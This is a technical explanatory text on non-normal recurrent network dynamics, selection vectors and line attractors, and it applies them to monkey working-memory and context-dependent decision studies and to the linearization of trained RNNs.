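Pagan and colleagues warn against building intuitions on normal dynamics. A random matrix has zero probability of being exactly symmetric, and they see no reason for training to produce symmetry unless someone imposes it, as in Hopfield networks, a classic model of memory. This argument rules out exact symmetry but does little to constrain the angle between the two directions, since a matrix can be non-normal and still very close to normal. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes trained networks that were all non-normal, but those that started from orthogonal matrices, which are normal, stayed close to normal because training changed them little. Even these networks amplified some inputs transiently.

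Two more specific facts give reason to expect a sizeable asymmetry. In the brain, when an excitatory neuron and an inhibitory neuron connect to each other, the two weights have opposite signs. In a model, M can be asymmetric even if the weight matrix W is symmetric, because the slopes φ′(h*) scale the columns of W by different amounts if some units are closer to saturation than others. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) accordingly analyses its trained networks with separate left and right eigenvectors and does not assume that the vectors in either set are perpendicular to each other.

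A common measure of non-normality is Henrici's index,

H = √(1 − Σ|λ_j|² / ‖M‖²)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. It is 0 for a normal matrix and approaches 1 for an extremely non-normal one. The example with w = 10 has H = 0.995. But H describes the matrix as a whole, and all the non-normality may lie among the decaying modes, in which case s still equals ρ. A high index makes a large angle plausible without establishing it.

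### Sensitivity to weight errors

The length of the selection vector, |s| = 1/cos θ, is 10.05 in the example. Numerical analysts call this the condition number of the eigenvalue, which measures how far the eigenvalue can move when the matrix changes slightly. The documentation for *condeig*, a MathWorks function that computes it, defines it as the reciprocal of the cosine of the angle between the left and right eigenvectors.

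To see why, suppose that the weights are slightly wrong, so that M becomes M + δM. The slow eigenvalue λ shifts by δλ and its eigenvector by δρ:

(M + δM)(ρ + δρ) = (λ + δλ)(ρ + δρ)

Subtracting Mρ = λρ and dropping products of two small terms leaves

M δρ + δM ρ ≈ λ δρ + δλ ρ

Now multiply by sᵀ on the left. Because sᵀM = λsᵀ, the terms with δρ cancel, and because s·ρ = 1,

δλ ≈ sᵀ δM ρ

The effect of an error in the connection from unit k to unit j is therefore proportional to s_j ρ_k. Errors have the largest effect in connections from units that hold the memory to units that strongly influence it.

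In the example, the connection from the first unit to the second should be zero. If it is 0.01 instead, the formula gives an eigenvalue shift of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The exact eigenvalue solves λ² + λ − 0.1 = 0 and is 0.092. The error creates a feedback loop in which the stored total weakly drives the second unit, which feeds back into the total with weight w = 10. The total grows almost a hundredfold in 50 time units, or 5 seconds if the second unit's time constant is 100 milliseconds. With an error of −0.01, the eigenvalue is −0.113, and the total decays with a time constant of about 9 units. If w were 0, neither error would affect the eigenvalue.

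That error is the worst possible single-entry error for this network, but errors spread over all the weights have a comparable effect. If every entry of M has an independent random error with standard deviation ε, the shift in the eigenvalue has a standard deviation of ε|s||ρ|, or ε/cos θ. The worst-case bound also contains the factor 1/cos θ. Karow describes the set of values that an eigenvalue can reach under errors of size up to ε. For a simple eigenvalue and small ε, this set is roughly a disc whose radius is the condition number times ε. When θ is 84 degrees, an integrator needs weights about ten times as precise as those of a symmetric integrator that holds its total for the same time. Fee's estimate for the eye-movement integrator, a precision of one part in 300, corresponds to a single feedback loop, which doesn't need this extra precision.

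MathWorks adds that a large condition number means the matrix is close to a matrix with repeated eigenvalues. In the example, an error of −0.025 in the same entry makes both eigenvalues equal −0.5, so the network no longer has a slow mode.

How much this matters depends on how the errors arise. If each weight is wrong by 1% of its own value, an absent connection stays absent. Only the error in the first unit's self-excitation, which has to cancel its leak exactly, then affects the eigenvalue, and the shift is just 0.01. A circuit with no return path from the memory to the units that feed it can therefore be fairly robust even when the angle is large. A recurrent network in which any unit may connect to any other doesn't have this protection.

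### Noise along the line attractor

Noise raises a similar problem. Suppose that random fluctuations keep pushing the hidden state, with covariance matrix Σ per unit time. Since relaxation leaves the running total s·δ unchanged, its only random changes come from the noise itself. Its variance grows by

sᵀΣs

per unit time. If the noise is isotropic, meaning independent and equally strong in every unit, then Σ = σ²I and the rate is σ²|s|² = σ²/cos²θ.

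A large angle between the selection vector and the line-attractor direction can cancel one of the main advantages of a line attractor, which is that it stores only a small part of the noise entering the network. In a symmetric network of 100 units, noise enters with a total variance of 100σ² per unit time, and the network stores only a hundredth of it. A nonsymmetric network of the same size with an angle of about 84 degrees stores about 101σ², slightly more than the total that enters.

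The table below lists the effects of the connection w in the two-unit network. The fourth column gives the slow eigenvalue when the lower-left entry of M has an error of 0.01.

| w | θ | Lasting effect of the best unit pulse | Slow eigenvalue after the error | Variance of the stored noise, relative to w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 | 0.0099 | 2 |
| 3 | 72° | 3.16 | 0.029 | 10 |
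| 10 | 84° | 10.05 | 0.092 | 101 |

The third column might suggest that a large angle makes for a better memory, since the best pulse leaves ten times as much behind. But isotropic noise accumulated over a time T has variance σ²|s|²T. For a unit pulse along s, the ratio of the squared signal to the noise variance is

|s|² / (σ²|s|²T) = 1/(σ²T)

whatever the angle. The network amplifies the signal and the noise alike.

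The angle does help against noise that arrives after the amplification. If reading out the total adds an error with variance η², the ratio becomes

|s|² / (σ²|s|²T + η²) = 1/(σ²T + η² cos²θ)

Take σ² = 0.001, T = 100 and η² = 1. The symmetric network then has a ratio of 0.91, and the network with w = 10 has a ratio of 9.1. Without the readout error, both would have a ratio of 10. So a large angle can almost eliminate the harm from a noisy readout, but it can't reduce the noise that accumulates in the memory. (A readout of the first unit alone does slightly better than this, because the second unit has not yet passed on the latest noise. For large w, the saving is worth about 1.5 time units of noise, which is negligible after a long delay.)

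This assumes that the pulse lies along s. In the network with w = 10, a pulse along ρ leaves the state displaced by only 1, while the accumulated noise is the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 101 times lower. A network with a large angle between s and ρ therefore holds a pulse along ρ much worse than a symmetric network.

The task often fixes the effective input i, and the noise need not be isotropic. The signal-to-noise ratio is then (s·i)²/(sᵀΣs), where Σ is the noise covariance. This ratio depends on the direction of s but not on its length, and it is highest when s is parallel to Σ⁻¹i, which gives little weight to noisy directions. The attractor direction ρ does not appear in the ratio, so a network can increase the ratio without changing the direction along which it stores the total.

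If instead the network is fixed and the input can be chosen, the best input after a long delay is still s, even if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, because the accumulated noise does not depend on the input. This no longer holds when several modes still carry information at readout. *Optimal Memory Encoding Through Fluctuation–Response Structure* (2026) covers the general case and gives a method for choosing the input direction from two measurements, the system's spontaneous fluctuations and its response to small perturbations. The aim is to put information into modes that decay slowly and have little noise.

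Over shorter times, non-normal networks can also retain a signal better when the state itself is noisy. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) summarises the main result, from Ganguli and colleagues (2008). They fed a signal into linear networks with noisy units and calculated how much information the present state holds about the signal k steps earlier. Summed over all k, this information is 1 in the normal networks that the summary compares, but proportional to N in some non-normal networks of N units.

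A chain in which each unit passes twice its value to the next shows how this is possible. After k steps, the chain has multiplied the squared signal by 4^k. If each unit receives noise of variance 1 at every step, the noise variance in the unit the signal has reached is 1 + 4 + … + 4^k. The ratio of squared signal to noise variance is 1, then 0.80, then 0.76, and it levels off at 0.75, so each additional unit adds about 0.75 to the total. Noise that enters further along the chain is amplified less than the signal, and noise that enters the first unit earlier or later than the signal is in a different unit. But the signal disappears when it reaches the end of the chain, and until then the activity doubles at every step. A line attractor has no such time limit, but it keeps adding new noise to the running total it holds.

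### Loading a working memory

Stroud and colleagues tested a prediction of this theory in the brain. Two monkeys saw a cue at one of six locations for a quarter of a second, remembered its location through a delay of varying length, and then moved their eyes to where it had been. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex carry information about the location throughout the delay, but their pattern of activity changes. A decoder trained on late activity performs near chance on activity from the cue period, and vice versa. Neuroscientists call this dynamic coding. This change is puzzling if the cue simply pushes the state towards the pattern that will store it.

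The puzzle disappears if the cue pushes the state along the selection vector of a non-normal network. Stroud and colleagues express this in terms of the "most amplifying" direction, the input direction that produces the largest activity over time. Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal information loading into working memory in prefrontal cortex explains dynamic coding*, an earlier version of the same work, compute it from a matrix called the observability Gramian:

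Q = ∫ e^(Mᵀt) CᵀC e^(Mt) dt

The matrix C describes how observers read out the state. For a unit pulse i, the number iᵀQi is the total squared output over time, so the most amplifying direction is the eigenvector of Q with the largest eigenvalue.

For a perfect integrator and a long delay, this direction tends to s. The matrix e^(Mt), the continuous-time counterpart of M^k, approaches ρsᵀ. The integrand therefore approaches

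s (ρᵀCᵀCρ) sᵀ = |Cρ|² ssᵀ

The integral up to time T is T|Cρ|² ssᵀ plus terms that stay bounded. As T grows, the first term dominates, and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is s. The readout affects the size of this term but not its direction, as long as Cρ is not zero.

The integral of a perfect integrator's squared output over infinite time diverges, so Stroud and colleagues add a small leak of 0.01 before computing Q. In the two-unit example with w = 10, the direction computed with this leak is less than a tenth of a degree from s.

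For a very short delay, s is not the best input. Stroud and colleagues describe a trade-off between speed and accuracy. An input along the stored pattern produces that pattern immediately, while the most amplifying input takes time to reach the pattern but produces more of it. In the example, the pulse to the second unit overtakes the pulse to the first after only 0.105 time units because w is large. Stroud and colleagues therefore expect the two directions to be nearly aligned in areas that need information at once, such as sensory areas, and nearly perpendicular in areas that hold information over a delay.

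Their simulations confirm the advantage of the most amplifying input in larger networks. In 100 randomly connected linear networks of 1,000 units each, without symmetry, this input overlapped little with the stored pattern at first but ended with far more overlap than an equally large input along that pattern. Random inputs ended with little overlap. The ranking was the same with noise. These comparisons vary the input while holding the network fixed, so they do not show that a network benefits from a large angle between the two directions. A network can also compensate for a poorly chosen input by having less noise, so good decoding at the end of the delay is not evidence that the input was optimal.

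Nonlinear networks gave similar results. The simplest test case in the preprint by Stroud and colleagues resembles the two-unit example, with a one-way connection of strength 3:

da/dt = a − a³ + 3b,  db/dt = −b

The network stores one of two memories, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), instead of a continuous total. At the saddle between them, the left eigenvector of the growing mode is parallel to (1, 1.5), so a small push to the second unit has 1.5 times as much effect on which memory the network settles into as an equal push to the first.

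The recordings came from 438 neurons in one monkey and 625 in the other. Dynamic coding alone would not distinguish optimal inputs from random ones, since both start out nearly perpendicular to the stored pattern. Stroud and colleagues therefore fitted a 20-dimensional linear system to the first second after cue onset and found its five most amplifying and five most persistent directions. They measured how much of the variation between cues lay in each set. Five random directions would capture about a quarter of it.

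The overlap with the amplifying directions started high and fell, while the overlap with the persistent directions started near chance and rose. If the brain used random inputs, both should have started near chance. In the preprint, the initial amplifying overlap was above chance in both monkeys (p < 0.01), while the initial persistent overlap did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.16 and 0.25). The crossover did not appear when the researchers shuffled the time points or analysed only the late delay. The fitted weight matrices typically had a largest eigenvalue between 0.95 and 1.05, where 1 corresponds to a perfect integrator, so the linear theory at least applies to the regime found by the fits.

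The fitted systems had an average Henrici index of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the random networks. Stroud and colleagues contrast this with the index of about 0.3 that *Learning shapes cortical dynamics to enhance integration of relevant sensory input* reports for mouse visual cortex during a task without a delay. The difference is in the direction they predict, but the two results come from different species, tasks and fitting methods.

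Stroud and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks of 50 units on the monkeys' task. All of them used amplifying directions early on, although the training penalised only errors and high activity. The full crossover depended on the timing requirement used in training. Networks that had to report the location correctly from cue onset kept a stable code throughout, and those that had to be correct only after the response signal mostly passed activity along in sequence. The networks that resembled the recordings had to reach a stable code shortly before that signal. Stroud and colleagues argue that this requirement suits the prefrontal cortex, but they had the recordings to compare with, so the match is weaker evidence than the crossover itself.

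The main limitation of the recordings is that nobody perturbed the neural activity in chosen directions to see which perturbations lasted. The amplifying directions come from a model fitted to averaged trials, and the researchers measured the overlaps on activity generated by that same model. Early in the delay, the amplifying and persistent directions together captured less than half of the variation in activity. Stroud and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining activity passes through intermediate directions on its way to the stored pattern. They also acknowledge that the apparently steady activity late in the delay may partly result from averaging over trials with bursts and oscillations.

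*Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics* (Ritter and Chadwick, 2026) describes a newer model without a line attractor. Ritter and Chadwick optimised the connections for resistance to noise and low energy use. The resulting networks rotated their activity and, they report, match some features of prefrontal recordings better. It makes sense that such an optimisation would move away from line attractors, which accumulate isotropic noise at the same rate relative to the best signal whatever the angle between s and ρ. In its assessment, eLife calls the evidence incomplete because the networks are linear, the training is specific to one kind of task, and the comparisons with other models are limited.

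## A network that picks motion or colour by context

The selection vector can change direction while the line attractor keeps its own, so one network can add an input to its total in one context and ignore the same input in another. Mante and colleagues found such a network while trying to explain recordings from monkeys that judged either the motion or the colour of the same moving dots. Their evidence comes from both the recordings and the network, but they identified the selection vector only in the network.

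### The task and the recordings

Two adult male rhesus monkeys, A and F, watched a patch of red and green dots for 0.75 seconds. On each trial, some of the dots drifted together to the left or right, and one colour was more common than the other. A cue at the point where the monkey held its gaze indicated the context, which was whether to judge the motion or the colour. The cue appeared 0.65 seconds before the dots. After the dots disappeared, the monkey waited 0.3 to 1.5 seconds and then looked at one of two targets. It earned a reward if the target matched the dots' main direction in the motion context, or their main colour in the colour context.

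The strength of each signal, called its coherence, varied at random from trial to trial. For monkey A, motion coherence averaged about 5%, 15% or 50% in either direction, and colour coherence about 6%, 18% or 50% towards either colour. Six motion levels, six colour levels and two contexts gave 72 conditions. On roughly half of the trials, the motion and the colour favoured different targets, so a monkey that mixed the two signals would often have chosen wrongly. Over 163,187 trials for monkey A and 123,550 for monkey F, the relevant signal affected the choices strongly and the irrelevant signal affected them weakly.

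While the monkeys performed the task, Mante and colleagues recorded from the frontal eye field and the surrounding cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps to select and execute eye movements. They analysed 388 single-unit responses, each from one isolated neuron, and 1,014 multi-unit responses, each from several neighbouring neurons, and pooled the two kinds because they gave equivalent results. Most of the units were recorded in separate sessions, so the researchers constructed the "population state" by combining the units' average responses for each condition. This composite doesn't capture fluctuations that the units share within a single trial.

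### Axes for choice, motion, colour and context

Most units responded to a mixture of the coming choice, the context and the two sensory signals. To separate these influences, Mante and colleagues fitted each unit's firing rate with a linear regression. For unit k it has the form

r_k = β_k,choice · choice + β_k,motion · motion + β_k,colour · colour + β_k,context · context + constant

The choice coefficients of all the units form a vector in the space of population states. The motion, colour and context coefficients form three more. The researchers reduced the noise in these vectors by keeping only the part within the first 12 principal components, the directions in which the average responses varied most. They then made the four vectors perpendicular to one another and called them the axes of choice, motion, colour and context.

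The motion axis is what remains of the motion vector after subtracting its component along the choice axis. The two axes are perpendicular by construction, so their right angle is not a finding about the brain. The informative quantity is how much of the motion signal remains after the subtraction. A clear signal remained for motion in both monkeys and for colour in monkey A.

The trajectories along these axes were very reproducible. When the researchers split the trials into two sets and calculated trajectories from each, one set's trajectories explained on average 94% of the variance in the other's.

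### Four findings on the population activity

In both contexts, the population state moved gradually along the choice axis while the dots were visible, in opposite directions depending on the upcoming choice. This movement looks like a running total of the relevant evidence, and it resembles the choice signals that earlier studies had found in single neurons during motion tasks.

As the state moved along the choice axis, it also curved away from it along the motion or colour axis, and it was back near the choice axis by the time the dots disappeared. Stronger signals produced larger arcs, and the direction of each arc depended on which choice the signal favoured. Mante and colleagues interpret the arcs as momentary evidence, meaning the input itself rather than its accumulated total. On error trials the momentary evidence pointed towards the target that the monkey wrongly chose, but more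 weakly than on correct trials. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found much the same when they reanalysed the recordings in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*. In monkey A, the stimulus they decoded from error trials had the opposite sign to the real one, but in both monkeys they could decode the context correctly on most error trials. The monkeys therefore seem to have erred mainly by misperceiving the dots, and seldom by confusing the two tasks.

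Context had little effect on the directions of the choice, motion and colour axes, and only a weak effect on the size of the signals along them. Motion moved the state along the motion axis by a similar amount whether the monkey had to judge it or ignore it, and colour did the same along the colour axis in monkey A.

The context did change the location of the activity in state space, separating the trajectories of the two contexts along the context axis.

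### Early filtering, a turning input and a turning choice axis

A common explanation for this kind of flexibility is that sensory areas filter out irrelevant signals before they reach the circuit that makes the decision. If so, activity in the prefrontal cortex should not reflect irrelevant motion. Trajectories should also be straight if, as in the usual models of accumulation, evidence pushes the state directly along the choice axis.

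The recordings contradict both predictions for motion. Irrelevant motion of high coherence produced a larger deflection along the motion axis than relevant motion of intermediate coherence. Yet the irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choices, while the weaker relevant motion had a large effect. Irrelevant signals were somewhat smaller than relevant ones, but the difference was far too small to account for the behaviour. Mante and colleagues also report no consistent change in firing rates in monkey A's area MT, a visual area that processes motion. They do not show those data, but they cite two studies with similar tasks that also found no consistent modulation in the relevant sensory areas.

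Even if both signals reach the prefrontal cortex, the angle between the input and the choice axis might vary with context. The activity pattern that motion evokes could turn, so that it lies along the choice axis when motion is relevant and perpendicular to that axis when motion is irrelevant. Alternatively, the input could stay fixed and the choice axis could turn towards whichever signal is relevant. The researchers simulated both possibilities, along with early filtering, and analysed the simulated responses in the same way as the real ones. Each simulation produced trajectories clearly unlike those of the monkeys, for which the same set of axes applied in both contexts.

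The colour signal in monkey F is an exception. Across the units, its coefficients correlated strongly with those of choice, so little of the signal remained along the separate colour axis. This resembles early filtering, in which relevant evidence arrives already in the form of a choice. But a weak colour signal did appear along the colour axis in both contexts, which complete filtering would have prevented. Mante and colleagues conclude that they can neither accept nor reject early filtering for this signal. The other three combinations of monkey and signal count against the simple accounts. Aoi and colleagues also found that colour behaved differently in monkey F, whose choices followed the colour signal somewhat less steeply than the motion signal.

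### Training a network on the same problem

In the recordings, the same input apparently moved the state along a shared choice axis in one context but not in the other. The recordings did not show how this happened, so Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a version of the task to find a mechanism that could produce it.

At every time step the network received one number for motion and one for colour, each drawn at random around the strength of the signal on that trial. Two other inputs, each 1 or 0, indicated the context. Every unit received all four inputs. A weighted sum of the units gave the output, which had to be +1 at the end of the stimulus if the relevant evidence favoured one choice and −1 if it favoured the other. The researchers started with random weights and adjusted them by backpropagation, the standard method of changing each weight to reduce the error. They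 specified only the correct answer, not how the network should select an input or add it up.

In 14,400 test trials, the output closely followed the sum of the relevant evidence up to a limit, and the irrelevant evidence did not affect it, so the network was more selective than the monkeys. Its population activity showed the same four features as theirs, including similar-sized arcs away from the choice axis in both contexts.

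The researchers then searched for fixed points with the motion and colour inputs off and the context input on. In each context they found many, arranged approximately in a line along the choice axis. The two lines are separated along the context axis and never exist together, because one requires the motion context signal and the other requires the colour context signal. At each fixed point, one eigenvalue was close to zero and all the others had strongly negative real parts, so each line was an approximate line attractor. Each line had a stable fixed point at either end, with an output of +1 at one and −1 at the other.

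The context signal is an extra input that stays constant throughout the trial and doesn't change the weights. It can change how the network treats motion because it moves some units onto flatter parts of φ and others onto steeper parts. The recurrent Jacobian M depends on these slopes, so its eigenvectors change with the context. This lets a nonlinear network with one set of weights behave like two different linear networks.

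### The pulse experiment

To find out how inputs affect the network in these two linear regimes, Mante and colleagues replaced the long, noisy stimulus with a single 1-millisecond pulse of motion or colour. They started the network at one of its fixed points, applied the pulse, and let the state relax with no further sensory input. They repeated this from the other fixed points and in both contexts, then averaged the resulting paths.

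A motion pulse pushed the state off the line attractor and also some distance along it. This immediate movement along the line was about the same in both contexts. After the pulse ended, relaxation in the motion context carried the state further along the line in the same direction, so the final movement was large. In the colour context, relaxation carried the state back, cancelling the movement the pulse had caused. Colour pulses produced a large lasting movement in the colour context and almost none in the motion context.

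The selection vector s accounts for all four cases, because the state relaxes along a path perpendicular to s. Within each context, s pointed in a highly consistent direction at all the fixed points, aligned with the relevant input and perpendicular to the irrelevant one. (The accepted manuscript uses the stronger word "parallel" where the journal version has "aligned".) This consistency let the network select the right input regardless of the total it had already stored. The paths predicted by the linear approximation also matched those of the full network well.

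The two-unit network from the previous section, in which b decays and drives a with strength w, can reproduce the whole experiment if the context changes the sign of w. Its line attractor is the a-axis in both contexts, and s = (1, w). Let w be 1 in the motion context and −1 in the colour context. Let a motion pulse push the state by (1, 1) and a colour pulse by (1, −1). Every pulse then moves the state 1 unit along the line at once, and relaxation decides the rest:

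| Context | Selection vector | Pulse | Movement along the line at once | Movement during relaxation | Lasting movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | (1, 1) | Motion | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| Motion | (1, 1) | Colour | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Colour | (1, −1) | Motion | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Colour | (1, −1) | Colour | 1 | +1 | 2 |

After a motion pulse in the motion context, the state goes from (1, 1) through (1.63, 0.37) and (1.86, 0.14) to (2, 0). In the colour context, it goes from (1, 1) through (0.37, 0.37) and (0.14, 0.14) back to (0, 0). The first three states in each sequence are one time unit apart. The displacement of b is the same in both contexts and decays at the same rate, but it increases a in the motion context and decreases it in the colour context.

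A tanh unit cannot reverse the sign of a connection, because its slope is never negative. But suppose b influences a by two routes, one excitatory and one inhibitory. A context signal that drives the units on one route into the flat part of φ leaves only the other route working, so the net effect of b on a can change sign. The trained network has many more units and routes, and the paper does not reduce its mechanism to a circuit like this.

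The same example shows why an ignored input still affects the activity. If a steady motion input pushes the state by (u, u) per unit time, b rises to u in both contexts and stays there until the input stops. In the motion context, a then increases at the rate 2u. In the colour context, the push along the line and the push back from b cancel, and the state comes to rest at (u, u), away from the line. In the trained network, too, trajectories ran parallel to the line attractor at a distance proportional to the strength of the input, and returned to it when the input ended.

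This conclusion depends partly on the choice of variables. Pagan and colleagues later pointed out that the 2013 study described the network by its units' activations. Context cannot change the effective input in those variables, so any context effect had to appear in the recurrent dynamics.

### Which inputs the mechanism can reject

Turning the selection vector cannot suppress every input. Since s·ρ = 1, an input exactly along the line attractor causes a lasting movement in every context. The network can ignore motion only because part of the motion input lies off the line, and the relaxation of that part can cancel the rest. This gives the arcs in the recordings a possible function. If monkey F's colour input really did arrive along the choice axis, the recurrent mechanism could not have removed it, and something would have had to weaken it beforehand.

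The regression cannot show whether it did, because accumulation also makes a signal resemble a choice. Mante and colleagues demonstrated this on their network, whose true input directions they knew from the weights. The regression recovered the true direction of the motion input quite accurately when motion was irrelevant, but when motion was relevant it produced a vector that lay largely along the line attractor. The same happens in the two-unit example. After 5 time units of steady motion input, the state is at about (9u, u) if motion is relevant and (u, u) if it is not, and only the irrelevant case gives the true input direction. The choice vector closely matched the line attractor in both contexts, so the choice axis is the most trustworthy of the axes as an estimate of the network's dynamics.

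Mante and colleagues note that the mechanism extends easily to more than two inputs. With K inputs, the selection vector in each context must be perpendicular to the K − 1 irrelevant inputs and have a nonzero dot product with both the relevant input and ρ. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, such a vector exists unless the relevant input or the attractor direction is a linear combination of the irrelevant inputs. Finding weights that produce the right vector in every context is harder, and the published network handles only two contexts.

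### Variants with urgency and an unstable midpoint

The network accumulated evidence almost perfectly, which the monkeys probably did not do. In both animals, activity drifted towards the choice that the recorded neurons preferred, regardless of the stimulus. This drift might be an urgency signal that pushes the animal to decide before time runs out. To test whether selection depends on a good line attractor, Mante and colleagues trained two more networks with the same basic architecture but different flaws in how they accumulated evidence.

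The researchers trained the urgency network to reproduce one of the two running totals in a race model at every moment, instead of only at the end. In this model, each choice has a total that drifts towards its own limit even without evidence, and the first to reach its limit determines the choice. The network also received an additional urgency input. In each context, it developed a single stable fixed point at the decision limit and a curved row of slow points leading to it. The state drifted so strongly along this row that the researchers do not consider the row even an approximate line attractor. Trajectories towards the preferred choice all ended at the same point, while those towards the other choice ended at different places depending on the coherence. The recordings show a similar asymmetry.

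The network with an unstable midpoint was trained only on strong stimuli, without internal noise. Such stimuli can be judged from a brief look, so training did not require the network to accumulate evidence for long. It had a saddle instead of the line attractor, with slow points only close to the saddle. Once displaced from the saddle, the state moved quickly to one of two stable points, and for a given choice it reached the same point regardless of the strength of the coherence.

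In both variants, the left eigenvector of the slow mode still selected the relevant input, and the input still moved the state along the corresponding right eigenvector. The linear approximation explains why this is possible. Near a slow point, let c be the leftover motion and μ the eigenvalue of the slow mode:

dδ/dt = Mδ + c + i

Multiplying by sᵀ, with sᵀM = μsᵀ, gives the rate of change of the total z = s·δ:

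dz/dt = μz + s·c + s·i

For a perfect line attractor, μ and c are both zero. Urgency adds a steady drift, s·c. An unstable midpoint makes μ positive, so the total grows by itself and early evidence counts for more than late evidence. In every case the input enters through s·i, so an input perpendicular to s contributes nothing, and a network can select well even if it accumulates badly. The equation holds only near the slow point. The two variants show that selection does not require a good line attractor, but they come from the same laboratory and use the same architecture, so they do not show that every imperfect integrator selects in this way.

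### Signals that fade in the monkeys and persist in the network

One difference between the network and the monkeys was too large to attribute to urgency or instability. Motion and colour inputs kept the network's state away from the choice axis for as long as they lasted, whereas the monkeys' neural trajectories curved back to the axis while the dots were still on the screen. Mante and colleagues suggest that the brain weakens the sensory inputs to the prefrontal cortex once it has reached a decision. Their network had no such mechanism, so its inputs stayed at full strength until the stimulus ended.

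A signal can also seem to fade because it moves to different units. The 2013 study tested for this by re-estimating the motion, colour and context axes at each moment. The moving axes captured about as much variance as the fixed ones, with a similar rise and fall, so the study concluded that the fading was real. Aoi and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the same recordings by letting each variable occupy several dimensions at once. Every variable needed at least two dimensions, and at least three in monkey A. Motion and colour at first moved the state along a single direction that resembled the 2013 axis. The signals then rotated into other directions and remained decodable throughout the stimulus.

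The rotation became prominent about 200 to 400 milliseconds after the dots appeared. At about 300 to 350 milliseconds, Aoi and colleagues could already decode the coming choice with more than 95% accuracy, and they suggest that the change in dynamics marks the moment of commitment. On this view, the sensory signals persist, and the network is inaccurate because it keeps each of them along one fixed direction. Aoi and colleagues, who include Mante, consider the selection mechanism compatible with the early part of the trajectories but say that it cannot readily explain the rotation. The evidence for rotation is weaker for colour in monkey F.

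Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found a related discrepancy when they fitted linear models to the recordings from monkey A and to simulated responses of a trained network. The network's inferred inputs were largely one-dimensional, while each of the monkey's inputs required three dimensions. In the monkey, accumulation had two phases, first along quickly decaying modes and later along slow ones. The trained network showed no sign of separate phases.

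### What came from the brain and what from the model

The recordings show that both sensory signals were present in the prefrontal cortex in both contexts, with the exception noted for monkey F, and that activity moved along a stable choice axis according to the relevant signal. They also show that context shifted the activity to a different region of state space. The fixed points, eigenvalues and selection vectors come from analysing the network. The central result of the pulse experiment also comes from the network, because nobody delivered a controlled pulse to the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and tracked how the activity relaxed.

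The pulse experiment showed that the overlap between the input and the line attractor is similar in both contexts, but only for the network. In the monkeys, the regression removed any such overlap by making the motion axis perpendicular to the choice axis. This allows an alternative that the three rejected accounts do not cover. Suppose the two-unit network has w = 0, so that s = ρ in both contexts, and receives a steady motion input of (2u, u) when motion is relevant and (0, u) when it is not. After 5 time units the state is at about (10u, u) in the motion context and (0, u) in the colour context. With the turning selection vector, the states were (9u, u) and (u, u). The deflection away from the choice axis is the same in all four cases, and the differences along that axis would be hard to detect in noisy recordings.

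Mante and colleagues rejected a model in which the input turned to point entirely along the choice axis when it was relevant, a much larger change than this one. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues later showed that this difference matters in practice, because models with subtly changing inputs fitted the monkeys' activity about as well as models with changing recurrent dynamics. Pagan and colleagues studied rats to tell such mechanisms apart.

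## How the choice of variables changes the two directions

Whether context seems to change the input or the selection vector depends partly on which variables describe the network, usually the units' activations, h, or their activities, r = φ(h). Neuroscientists usually interpret the activation as a neuron's membrane potential and the activity as its firing rate. Both describe the same network, but ρ and s generally point in different directions in each description. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023) worked out how to translate between the two descriptions in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs) before vs after the pointwise nonlinearity*.

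### Two linearizations of one network

In discrete time, the network obeys

h_t = W r_{t−1} + u_t,  r_t = φ(h_t)

where u is the external input that each unit receives. Eliminating r leaves a rule for the activations alone, and eliminating h leaves a rule for the activities alone:

h_t = Wφ(h_{t−1}) + u_t

r_t = φ(W r_{t−1} + u_t)

Let D be the gain matrix. It is diagonal, and its entries are the slopes φ′(h*) at the fixed point. A unit's gain is therefore the change in its output per small change in its net input. Expanding both rules around the same fixed point gives

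δh_t = WD δh_{t−1} + u_t

δr_t = DW δr_{t−1} + D u_t

WD scales each column of W by the gain of the sending unit, while DW scales each row by the gain of the receiving unit. The effective input is u when the variables are activations and Du when they are activities.

These equations describe the same system in different variables. A small change in a unit's activity is its gain times the change in its activation, so δr = Dδh, and multiplying the first equation by D on the left gives the second. The supplement to the rat study by Pagan and colleagues repeats the derivation in continuous time, where the matrices are −I + WD and −I + DW.

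Discretizing time with the forward Euler method, which advances the state by its velocity times a short step Δ, does not change the two directions. Caruso and Jarne (2023), in *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling*, prove that linearizing and discretizing in this way give the same result in either order. The discrete matrix is I + ΔM, which has the same eigenvectors as M, so ρ and s do not depend on the step size. They limit the result to Euler steps, but more accurate Runge–Kutta methods also keep the eigenvectors of M, because at a fixed point their steps linearize to polynomials in M.

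### Translating the eigenvectors

Let ρ_h be the attractor direction in activations, so that WDρ_h = λρ_h. Multiplying by D on the left gives

DW(Dρ_h) = λ(Dρ_h)

so Dρ_h is a right eigenvector of DW with the same eigenvalue. For the selection vector, start in activities with s_rᵀDW = λs_rᵀ and multiply by D on the right:

(s_rᵀD)WD = λ(s_rᵀD)

The translation rules are therefore

ρ_r = Dρ_h,  s_h = Ds_r

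A unit with low gain has a smaller share of ρ_r than of ρ_h, because its output changes little when its net input changes. It also has a smaller share of s_h than of s_r, because a change in its net input has little effect on the rest of the network.

The gains cancel in the products:

s_h·ρ_h = s_rᵀDρ_h = s_r·ρ_r

s_h·u = s_rᵀDu = s_r·(Du)

Both descriptions give the same value for s·i, the amount of an input that the network keeps, provided that ρ_r is exactly Dρ_h. Rescaling ρ to length 1 in each description instead makes s·i a distance in that description's own space, so the two values differ by the factor |Dρ_h|/|ρ_h|. The ratio between the lasting effects of two inputs is the same either way.

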